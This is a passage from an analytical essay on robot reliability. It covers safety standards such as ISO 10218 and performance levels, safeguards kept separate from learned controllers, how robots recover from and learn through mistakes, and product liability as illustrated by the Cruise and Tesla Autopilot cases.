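| c | Slight injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 38 years |
| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 114 years |
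| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,140 years |

Robot safety engineering therefore does take irreversibility into account. In the table, changing the injury from reversible to irreversible, with exposure and avoidability held constant, always raises the requirement by two levels. This cuts the highest permitted failure rate by a factor of 10 to 33, which adds one to one and a half nines of reliability. Frequent exposure and difficulty of avoidance each add one level.

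"Reversible" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate about robots and software. It means that the injury heals, as a bruise does, even though the robot can't undo it. The standard also treats severity and irreversibility as a single property. IFA puts a weaving-machine operator's broken fingers in the same class as being run over by a vehicle carrying tonnes of goods. Damage to the robot or its surroundings counts only if it endangers someone.

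The loaded vehicle, one of IFA's worked examples, drives itself around a factory. Its safety function is to stop when it approaches an obstacle. A collision at full speed would probably cause serious, irreversible injury, and people walk freely along its routes, so exposure is frequent. But it travels at only 3 to 5 kilometres an hour, so a pedestrian can usually step aside. Together, these factors give level d, or at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 100 such vehicles, each running 6,000 hours a year, could have one dangerous failure about every 20 months and still comply. If the vehicles went too fast for anyone to dodge, they would need level e, which is ten times stricter.

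A dangerous failure in this sense means that the vehicle can no longer stop for obstacles. For an injury to occur, someone must also be in its path and fail to move before the vehicle is repaired. The same three judgments would probably give level e for a full-size humanoid that works beside people and might topple onto them, since a person within reach has little time to get clear. Keeping people a few metres away could lower the level to d.

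### Separating safety from the task

Proving a rate of one failure per million hours by trial alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, by the rule of three. Safety engineers avoid such long trials by building safeguards from simple parts with known failure rates. IFA gives the example of a light barrier, which stops a machine when something interrupts a beam of light. The engineer lists each resistor, transistor and connector, looks up how often it fails, and works out which failures would leave the machine running when someone breaks the beam. These dangerous failures add up to 11.5 per billion hours. A regular self-test detects about 92% of them, leaving roughly one undetected per billion hours.

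For the highest level, designers use two channels that can each stop the machine alone, and self-tests that catch about 99% of dangerous failures. Two channels help less if the same cause can disable both, much as retrying helps a software agent less when its failures are correlated. The standard therefore requires designers to score at least 65 out of 100 for their precautions against shared causes, such as overheating and contamination.

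The required rate applies only to the safeguard, not the rest of the machine. IFA states that a performance level doesn't measure how often the machine works without a fault. A robot arm could drop every second part and stop 50 times a day and still have a level-d safeguard. Lundteigen explains that engineers can separate the safeguard from the machine's main controller so that the safeguard still works when the controller fails. If the two share hardware, the designer must show that the ordinary software can't block or delay the safeguard.

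This greatly reduces how reliable a learned controller needs to be. Suppose the neural network that controls an arm swings it towards someone once every 100 hours, and a separate light barrier stops the arm unless the barrier itself has failed. The barrier fails once per million hours, the highest rate level d permits, and staff test it once a day. A failure then goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, so the barrier is out of action for about 12 millionths of the time, and the arm reaches someone about once in 8 million hours. In the break-even formula, the barrier raises *q* to 99.9988%.

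The controller's reliability plays a small part in the standard. If accident records or reliability data show that a dangerous event is unlikely, the designer may lower the required level by one. But the main reason to improve the controller is that a robot doesn't get much done if it keeps triggering its safeguard.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, follows the same approach. Its 2025 revision was the first since 2011 and took experts from more than 20 countries about eight years, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). The standard sets default levels for individual functions. IBF Solutions lists level d for the stop that a protective device triggers and for keeping a robot below its reduced speed of 250 millimetres a second. The emergency stop button needs only level c, perhaps because it is a backup to the other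 safeguards. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, one way to meet the new minimum requirement is to have fewer than 4.43 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 258 years.

The revision also divides robots into two classes. Jacek Taczała, who manages industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag) and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. Anything above these limits is in Class II, which includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements. The class depends on what the arm can physically do, so a manufacturer can't move a powerful arm into Class I by limiting its speed in software. Class I robots can have less reliable safeguards because they can do less harm.

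### The safe state

All of this depends on the machine having a *safe state*, a condition it can enter in which it harms nobody. For most machines that means stopping. IFA describes the usual safe state as one with the power to the machine's outputs switched off, and distinguishes three ways of getting a motor to stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the safety system cuts the motor's power at once.
- In a category 1 stop, the motor brakes first and then loses power.
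- In a category 2 stop, the motor brakes and then stays powered so that it can hold its position.

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can use any of these ways of stopping, as long as it has a mechanical brake to keep it from sagging when the power goes off. Even then, stopping isn't always safe, because an arm that stops after pinning someone against a wall keeps them pinned. Powered gates therefore reverse when their edge touches an obstacle, and some machines have a separate function for releasing a trapped person.

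A walking robot falls over if it loses power. Agility Robotics says the third generation of its humanoid robot Digit relied on a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Agility later installed a dedicated safety computer on board, which takes over if the main controller has a software fault or makes a bad decision. It also gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

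A safeguard is harder to build for a biped than for a robot arm. An arm's safety system can often work by switching something off, which simple parts do very reliably. A biped has to keep balancing until it has stopped or sat down, so its battery, motors, joints and balance software all have to work during the emergency. If one of these caused the emergency, the robot may be unable to reach a safe state. Brooks considers wheeled robots inherently safer because they don't fall on anyone when the power fails.

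No published safety standard covered this problem when humanoids entered factories. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed a new standard, it explained that its industrial robot rules didn't address the risks of moving around, its driverless truck rules excluded balancing robots, and its service robot rules didn't apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay upright. It applies only in workplaces that keep the public out, and excludes household and medical robots. According to ISO, it was still a committee draft in mid-2026, so its requirements could change.

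### Where separation breaks down

A separate safeguard works well when it can rely on a simple rule, such as stopping the arm if anyone crosses a line. Digit 5 needs a more complicated safeguard because it moves through a space that people also use, so it relies on AI and new sensors to recognise when someone is nearby. Engineers cannot calculate how often a neural network will overlook a person from the failure rates of its electronic components. They have to establish the rate through testing, and it is difficult to prove that a failure is rare. Agility says that developers must measure the performance of such models and keep monitoring them after release in case conditions change.

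Detecting people reliably is still easier than making the whole robot reliable, because detecting a nearby person is a much narrower task than sorting parts, and the detector can stop the robot whenever a reading is uncertain. Agility is also adding safeguards that don't depend on Digit's own sensors. Koetsier describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and systems from FORT Robotics that extend the robot's sensing to the rest of its surroundings. If these safeguards fail independently of the onboard detector, neither they nor the detector have to be nearly perfect.

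Care work is much harder, because the robot's job is to touch people. Brooks notes that a robot looking after elderly people would have to let them lean on it and help them stand, wash and get out of bed. A light barrier is useless when the person is supposed to be within reach. Limiting the robot's force doesn't work either, because a 70-kilogram patient weighs about 690 newtons, nearly 14 times the force limit for a Class I robot. An arm too weak to injure the patient would also be too weak to lift them. The robot also can't just stop if something goes wrong halfway through a lift, because it has to put the patient down gently, which takes most of the abilities it was using to lift them.

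Barez's kettle poses a different kind of problem, because an arm can pour boiling water over a child while moving slowly, pressing on nothing and staying within all its limits. A safeguard that monitors speed and force can't detect what is in the kettle or where the water will go. It could keep the arm away from people altogether, as Barez proposes, but a robot handing someone a cup of tea has to come close. In these cases the controller's judgment has to be reliable, because no simpler system can distinguish a good action from a bad one.

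Homes combine several of these difficulties, whereas a factory can train its staff, mark its floors and keep children out. Agility expects robots that meet the public to need far more advanced safety technology and far more evidence that it works. Jonathan Hurst of Agility thinks household humanoids are more than ten years away, according to Stacker. His estimate lends some support to the view that injury risk is holding robots back, but only where engineers can't keep people away from the robot or handle safety separately from the task.

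### Counting injuries

Injury records are hard to interpret because they describe robots together with their safeguards. If few people are hurt by robots that work behind fences, the fences may be the main reason. IFA similarly cautions designers that, although a good accident record on comparable machines can justify a lower safety requirement, the requirement must never fall below the level those machines already meet, because nobody can predict whether weaker safeguards would lead to more accidents.

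Dramatic incidents involving humanoids are a poor measure of risk unless someone also counts the hours without one. Brooks's near miss shows that a Digit can fall close to a person, but not how often this happens. Agility complains that other companies' robots bump into or even strike people in demonstrations, and it blames those companies for neglecting safety. But Agility competes with these companies, and there is no count of operating hours for the demonstrations either.

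Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, we could only conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that injuries happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. Someone who works beside a robot for 2,000 hours a year could still be injured as often as about once every 11 years. These hours are also weak evidence about the risk of working beside Digit 5, because the earlier models stayed behind barriers and Digit 5 has new legs and sensors.

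Showing an injury rate below one per million hours would take about 3 million hours of operation without an injury, 46 times Agility's total so far. A fleet of 500 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, could log those hours in a year, but only if Agility's customers let the robots work among their staff before that injury rate had been shown.

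## Physical mistakes that robots can correct and learn from

A robot that drops a shirt hurts nobody and can usually pick the shirt up again. Levine thinks much of the work people want from robot arms is like this, and that robots can therefore improve in a way self-driving cars could not. He argued this when Patel asked why general-purpose robots wouldn't take as long to arrive as those cars had.

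Levine compares robots to children. No parent would put a teenager in a car alone to work out how to drive, but many would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, even though dishes break. A child who corrects a mistake at the sink still gets the dishes washed and learns how to avoid the mistake next time, while a new driver who drifts into oncoming traffic doesn't get that chance to learn. Levine adds that physical mistakes are easy to see. Anyone can tell that a T-shirt is badly folded, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer from an AI assistant may never find out. He thinks handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving, but that robots can start with a narrow job and learn from there.

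The comparison with children is more useful for judging how much harm a robot's mistakes will do than for predicting how quickly it will learn from them. A child who starts washing dishes has already spent years handling objects. Levine makes the same point about 16-year-old drivers, who have had a long time to learn about the world. Parents also make the job safer by giving the child the plastic bowls and washing the knives themselves. A robot's owner could do that too, but the robot would then do less of the work.

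### Correcting a mistake

To correct a mistake, a robot has to notice it, work out where everything is now, and then act to recover. Smith and Gini (1986), in *Reliable Real-time Robot Operation Employing Intelligent Forward Recovery*, distinguished two ways to recover. In *backward recovery*, the robot undoes its recent actions until it returns to a state it knows is correct. In *forward recovery*, it finds a route from its current state to one that the task would have reached anyway.

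Backward recovery suits software because a program's state is only information and can be restored exactly from a saved copy. Smith and Gini thought it worked poorly for robots. Robots can't reverse their movements exactly, trying to undo one may knock other parts out of place, and a robot that has fastened two parts together may have no tool for separating them. Smith and Gini preferred forward recovery. For example, an assembly robot that drops a part can leave it where it fell and take another from the feeder.

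Forward recovery requires the robot to understand much more about its situation, such as whether the falling part hit anything. In 1986, programmers had to foresee each kind of error, and the code for handling sensors and errors often made up 80% of a robot's program. Errors were also hard to detect because small variations are normal. A program that had worked hundreds of times could fail because one part was a slightly different size.

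Suppose a robot's gripper loses hold of a mug. There are three likely outcomes:

- The mug lands on the table within reach, and the robot picks it up. The mistake was reversible.
- The mug rolls out of reach, and somebody has to fetch it. The mistake was compensable, at the cost of a minute of that person's time.
- The mug breaks. The mistake was compensable only if the owner can replace the mug.

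Even if a robot's gripper fails in the same way each time it drops a mug, whether the robot can recover the mug intact depends on the height of the fall, the surface, the mug's material and the length of the robot's arm. A 300-gram mug lands with about 0.15 joules of energy after falling 5 centimetres, and about 2.6 after falling from a 90-centimetre counter. A robot's owner can therefore make its mistakes easier to correct without making them rarer, for example by having it carry things low over a padded table with a raised edge.

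Picking the mug up also takes skill. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm practise for six hours with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand for hanging it. A person had to rearrange the objects 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in only 2 had something left the robot's reach. So in 28 cases the obstacle was the robot's lack of skill. Fang and colleagues say that its training had included few situations of this kind. The list includes no breakages, although objects on a tabletop don't have far to fall.

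Robots that learn only by imitating people often compound their mistakes. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that a small mistake, such as missing a grasp, puts such a robot in a situation slightly unlike any in its training. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it even further from its training. Levine's argument assumes that the robot can correct its mistakes, but a robot trained by imitation is worst at handling the situations its mistakes create. Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, says this problem affects chatbots less because they produce a single output. A software agent working through a long task is more like the robot, since each step starts from the results of the last.

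### The cost of practice

Robots can learn to recover from mistakes through practice, but this takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, and someone has to put the objects back after most of them. In *π∗0.6*, the paper behind the company's post, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) taught robots to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds of 960 attempts each. If every attempt had lasted the ten minutes allowed in testing, each round would have taken 160 robot-hours, plus the time spent resetting the objects. A software developer avoids these resets by running each attempt on a fresh copy of the program.

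Robots also stop working while they practise. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots learning to pack phones into boxes. A fault interrupted one of them every 22 minutes on average, or roughly once every 35 hours for each robot. The others kept going, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time. The faults the paper describes, lost power and lost connections, aren't caused by clumsy movements, but they still interrupt practice on real machines.

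Simulation would avoid most of these problems. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says that simulation has worked well for walking, where a robot mainly needs a good model of its own body. To handle objects, it also needs a model of everything it touches. His colleague Tobi Springenberg gives an example from the box-assembly task that nobody would have thought to simulate. A new shipment of cardboard arrived with poorly cut perforations, and the robot began picking up two sheets stuck together.

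In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder still expects robots to be trained much as language models are, first by imitation and then by trial and error in simulated copies of real scenes. If he is right, physical mistakes will matter much less for training. The model that learned to push blocks and lift objects in simulation shows that some skills already transfer to real robots, though not yet dependably.

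Another approach is to have the robot reset things itself. *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 paper that Levine co-wrote and that Fang and colleagues cite, trained a robot's *policy* (the program that chooses its movements) to do a task, together with a second policy to put things back. Later researchers chose tasks so that finishing one set up another.

Fang and colleagues' own robot practises with the table as it is, rather than trying to restore the scene. A model identifies which of eight tasks are possible and favours the ones that the robot has been failing. If a cube is in the bowl, the robot might practise taking it out. In the six-hour run, it made 456 attempts and needed help after about one in 15. Over five runs, its average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

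This works because the eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Slicing bread can't be reversed, so a robot learning to do it needs someone to bring more bread after each attempt. Wasting one loaf matters little, but the waste and labor become significant over a thousand attempts. Irreversible mistakes can therefore slow a robot's learning even when none of them does serious harm.

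### Learning from errors on real robots

Amin and colleagues' robots first learned from human demonstrations and then practised. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes took control after a mistake to show the robot how to recover. A second neural network learned to estimate, at each moment, how far the robot was from finishing.

That estimate helps trace a failure back to its cause. If a robot picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle, it may have no difficulty until it tries to insert the holder. The estimate can get worse as soon as the robot makes the bad grasp, which identifies the grasp as the mistake. The policy then trains on all the attempts, with each action labeled good or bad, and in use it receives an instruction to produce good actions.

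Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items the robots completed per hour, and roughly halved their failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. According to the paper, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, though the company's post describes an 18-hour run, from 5:30am to 11:30pm. Another robot folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and a third assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

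These long runs show that the robots could keep working after mistakes, but they don't show that mistakes were rare. At 90% reliability, one espresso in ten goes wrong. However, the failures were often minor. In box assembly, most happened because the robot ran out of time.

Human corrections helped fix some mistakes. Springenberg says the espresso robot used to press down on the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, and that 30 to 50 corrected attempts fixed this. The robots folding T-shirts and shorts improved without corrections, completing 50% more items per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts. In a stricter test, where the shirt's collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%.

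Levine's claim that a robot learns from corrected mistakes seems true but too narrow. A robot can also learn from a mistake that nobody corrects, by comparing it with attempts that went better. Mistakes have to do little damage mainly so that the robot can make enough attempts to compare.

The 96-robot project made more use of this. Its method takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure and finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trains the shared policy more heavily on what those robots did, so the policy learns movements that worked in the situations where it needs practice. The table shows failure rates before and after this stage, measured over 120 attempts per task on two robots not used in the training.

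| Task | Robots practising | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

The average failure rate fell from 19% to 2.7%. People steering the same model of robot by remote control failed about 19% of the time, so the robots ended up more reliable at these tasks than human operators. Before this stage, human corrections had already raised the average success rate from 36% to 81%. People still had to reset the scene and judge every attempt.

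An average of 97.3% is a large improvement but still short of two nines (99%). The individual figures are also uncertain. The 1.7% failure rate for packing phones comes from two failures in 120 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5.9%.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports lower success rates than the team had hoped for. An operator had steered the robot into trouble by hand to collect examples of recovery, and the team suspected that these failures differed from the ones the robot would have got into by itself. If so, a robot may need to learn from its own mistakes, which is possible only where those mistakes are tolerable.

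Learning from one kind of mistake doesn't necessarily help a robot with other tasks. Springenberg says learning to press coffee more gently did not make the robot better at folding boxes. However, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single general model that matches specially trained ones on a wide range of tasks, so a robot may not need a separate model for each job.

### Noticing and forgiving mistakes

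Levine's claim that physical mistakes are visible is well supported for simple tasks. Fang and colleagues showed five AI models 100 pairs of photographs, taken before and after a robot attempted a task, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The best model agreed with the human label for every pair, and the others agreed for 95% to 98% of them. But some software mistakes are just as easy to spot, such as a program failing its tests, so Levine's contrast between a shirt and a chatbot's answer is weaker for software agents whose work can be checked automatically.

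People can also overlook a physical mistake that happens in front of them. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. In one video, it threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. Of the people who saw this video, 42% said the robot had successfully moved the bottle.

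The study mainly examined how failures affect people's confidence in a robot. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their score was this rating, counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. Each participant saw one of eleven opening videos, which showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score after that video.

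| What the robot did first | Never moved the bottle | Then moved the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | | +1.31 |

People who saw the robot recover were about as confident in it as those who saw no mistake. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference in confidence among the six videos that ended in success, although with about 30 people per video they could have missed a modest difference. Confidence also returned after an uncorrected failure. After everyone had watched two more successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, but those who had first seen an uncorrected failure still scored slightly lower on average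 (3.88 against 4.58).

This weakens Brooks's commercial argument that customers need a robot to work every time. People seem willing to forgive at least one mistake if the robot then finishes the job. But they were only watching videos, the trash wasn't theirs, and none of them had to live with a robot that failed every day.

People's confidence also didn't follow the harm done. It fell most after the failed grasp, which pushed the bottle but changed almost nothing, and the robot could simply have tried again. It didn't fall after the robot threw away a thermos, which would be lost for good if nobody noticed before the trash went out. The evidence that the effect on confidence differed by type of failure is weak (*p* = 0.034, or 0.068 after a correction for running several tests), but it gives no reason to expect customers to worry most about the most harmful mistakes.

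### Mistakes too serious for practice

Levine accepts that in some tasks, mistakes are too dangerous for a robot to learn by making them. His answer is common sense, meaning reasonable guesses about what will happen in situations the robot has never experienced. A language model can predict what may happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no self-driving car could do in 2009.

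Recognising a hazard is only part of avoiding it. A robot carrying hot soup also has to see that this patch of floor is wet and cross it without falling. The espresso robot's model had trained on millions of episodes, according to Springenberg, but it still needed corrections before it stopped pressing too hard. Common sense should prevent some dangerous mistakes, but Levine offers no evidence that it prevents enough of them. Hausman, who is more cautious, says that tasks where failure could be catastrophic may not be the best ones to start with, and he has similar doubts about homes, partly because of safety and privacy. Levine's company therefore agrees with the common view that the consequences of failure limit where robots can work.

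Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, proposed a stricter rule for situations that a robot's designers had not foreseen: "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo". In one version, the robot simulates an action before taking it, estimates how much effort it would take to return to the starting state, and doesn't act if it can't return. In tests with a movable obstacle, the rule allowed a robot to push the obstacle aside when it could reverse the push, so the robot could cover more of the floor.

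The rule depends on the robot's predictions, and a robot that misjudges its grip on a vase may also misjudge whether it can put the vase back. The rule would also forbid a lot of harmless work. Levine hopes that people will one day be able to ask a robot to make a salad, but slicing a cucumber cannot be undone. A workable rule would have to let the robot slice the cucumber but stop it from pouring boiling water near a child, so the robot would need to estimate how bad the result could be as well as whether anyone could undo it.

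## Liability, regulation and insurance

A robot and a software agent can each do $100,000 of damage, but their makers may owe very different amounts. The loss *L* in the break-even formula falls first on whoever suffers it, and the law determines how much of it the maker has to pay. Under American law, a company is much more likely to have to pay for a broken leg than for lost sales.

### What a maker owes for an injury

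Someone injured by a machine in the United States can usually sue its maker on two grounds, one of which is *negligence*. The injured person has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote reasonable care as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the harm the accident would do.

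Suppose padding costs $200 a robot and would prevent a $500,000 injury that otherwise happens with one robot in 1,000. The expected harm is $500 a robot, so a maker that leaves out the padding is negligent. If the injury happened with only one robot in 5,000, the expected harm would be $100 and the maker could leave out the padding without being negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows that negligence law requires more care where failures do more harm, and doesn't require makers to prevent every failure.

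Under *strict product liability*, the maker owes damages if a defect in the product caused the injury, however careful the maker was. This rule applies fully if one robot leaves the factory with a cracked joint, because that robot departs from its own design. But if every robot has the same fault, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to Hand's test. A neural network that misjudges where people are standing is the same on every robot, so courts would probably treat its mistakes as design faults. The injured person might then need expensive expert evidence that a safer design was feasible.

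An injured person can sue on either ground without having a contract with the maker. New York's highest court dropped the contract requirement for negligence in MacPherson v. Buick (1916), and later courts let bystanders sue under strict liability too. Employees generally can't sue their own employer over an injury at work, because workers' compensation insurance pays them instead, but they can sue the company that made the machine. A warehouse worker hurt by a humanoid therefore has a reason to sue its maker even if the employer was also careless.

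### Financial losses and contracts

Under the *economic loss rule*, someone who has suffered only a financial loss generally can't recover it through a negligence or product liability claim. The US Supreme Court set out the usual reasoning in East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), a maritime case about faulty ship turbines. If a product damages only itself, the buyer has lost the benefit of a bargain, and buyers and sellers can divide that risk in their contract. States apply the rule differently and make exceptions, such as for fraud. US courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

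Software contracts usually put most of the risk on the customer. A common clause caps the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, and another excludes claims for lost profits. If a shop pays $12,000 a year for a software agent that scrambles its orders and costs it $100,000 in sales, the shop can recover at most $12,000, and possibly nothing. The bank JPMorgan similarly leaves customers to bear the losses that their own AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

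A robot maker can put the same clauses in its contract with a warehouse, but they don't bind a visitor whose leg the robot breaks, because the visitor didn't sign the contract. The warehouse can promise to reimburse the maker, but that doesn't change what the visitor can claim.

| A $100,000 loss | What the maker may owe under US law |
|---|---|
| A robot breaks a visitor's leg | The full loss, if the maker was careless or the robot defective |
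| Medical software causes an overdose that injures a patient | Also the full loss, if the patient can prove fault or a defect |
| A robot stops and halts a customer's production line | Whatever the contract allows |
| A software agent scrambles a customer's orders | Whatever the contract allows |

The law therefore distinguishes between kinds of harm, and robots create more liability mainly because they more often cause the kinds that the law compensates. In the shop's case, the contract cap limits the vendor's *L* to $12,000, and the shop bears the other $88,000. The cap lowers the vendor's cost of selling an unreliable agent without lowering the shop's cost of using it, so the shop still needs the agent to be just as reliable.

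### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The car's detection system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

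E&E News reports in *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* that the Cruise car didn't cause the original accident. The dragging was a separate failure that happened as the car pulled over. Engineers rely on pulling over as a safe state because it is normally safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where another car may hit the stopped one, but in this case it was the most dangerous thing the car could have done.

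The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and left out the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that was supposed to cover what happened after the crash but also omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day but didn't correct its account in another report ten days after the crash.

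California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger to the public and Cruise's misleading account. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. The company purged its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). In November 2024 it admitted giving NHTSA a false record. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

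| Cost | Amount | Caused by |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports | Injury |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | $112,500 | Concealment |
| NHTSA fine | $1.5 million | Concealment |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | Concealment |
| Suspended permits and an idle fleet | Unknown, but probably far more than the rest | Both |

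The NHTSA figure comes from *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The three penalties for concealment total about $2.1 million, well below the reported settlement for the injury. The suspension mattered much more, but it is hard to say how much of it Cruise could have avoided by being honest. California might have suspended the permits over the dragging alone. But Cruise changed its software within weeks to stop cars from pulling over in such cases, and a regulator that trusted the company might have let its cars back on the road soon afterwards.

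GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was already losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter before the crash, so the whole $10 billion can't be attributed to that one accident. Waymo kept operating in San Francisco under the same regulators, so the rules there didn't make the business impossible.

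### The verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

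In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

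The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. It argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (Electrek) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

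Tesla has settled several other suits since the verdict. One was over a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire engine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Tesla's legal costs therefore probably exceed what the public record shows.

### How liability can exceed the harm

The Tesla verdict made a failure more expensive than the harm it did, rather than only changing who pays for that harm. The jury blamed Tesla for 33% of the accident, and the company's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, so the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. Tesla's total bill is nearly twice that amount.

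Most of the excess depends on what the company did and said rather than on how often its product fails. After the February ruling, the victims' lawyer said Tesla was finally facing consequences for misrepresenting what Autopilot could do. Describing a car accurately may do more to reduce the cost of each lawsuit than making the car more reliable, although greater reliability does reduce the number of lawsuits.

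A robot maker can also face a lawsuit over safety before anyone gets hurt. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

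Gruendel's lawsuit is an employment case, so any damages would compensate him for losing his job. But if a Figure robot later injured someone, that person's lawyers would want to know what the safety chief had told the company. A jury is more likely to award punitive damages against a company that knew of a danger and ignored it.

A regulator's order can cost a company more than a lawsuit because it can stop every robot at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each earn $100 a day, and one of them does $1 million of harm. If a regulator stops the whole fleet for six months, the company loses about $18 million more. With 10,000 robots, it would lose about $180 million for the same injury. The cost of one serious failure therefore grows with the size of the fleet.

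Stopping the whole fleet is often reasonable because the robots run the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in the others. Part of the company's loss is therefore the cost of preventing further injuries. The rest may come from the length of the investigation or from a regulator's loss of trust, as in Cruise's case.

Regulators can stop software as well. Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023. But driverless taxis in California need permits before they can carry passengers, while a company can generally release a software agent without one. Many other robots don't need operating permits either, so Cruise's experience applies more to robotaxis than to dishwashing robots.

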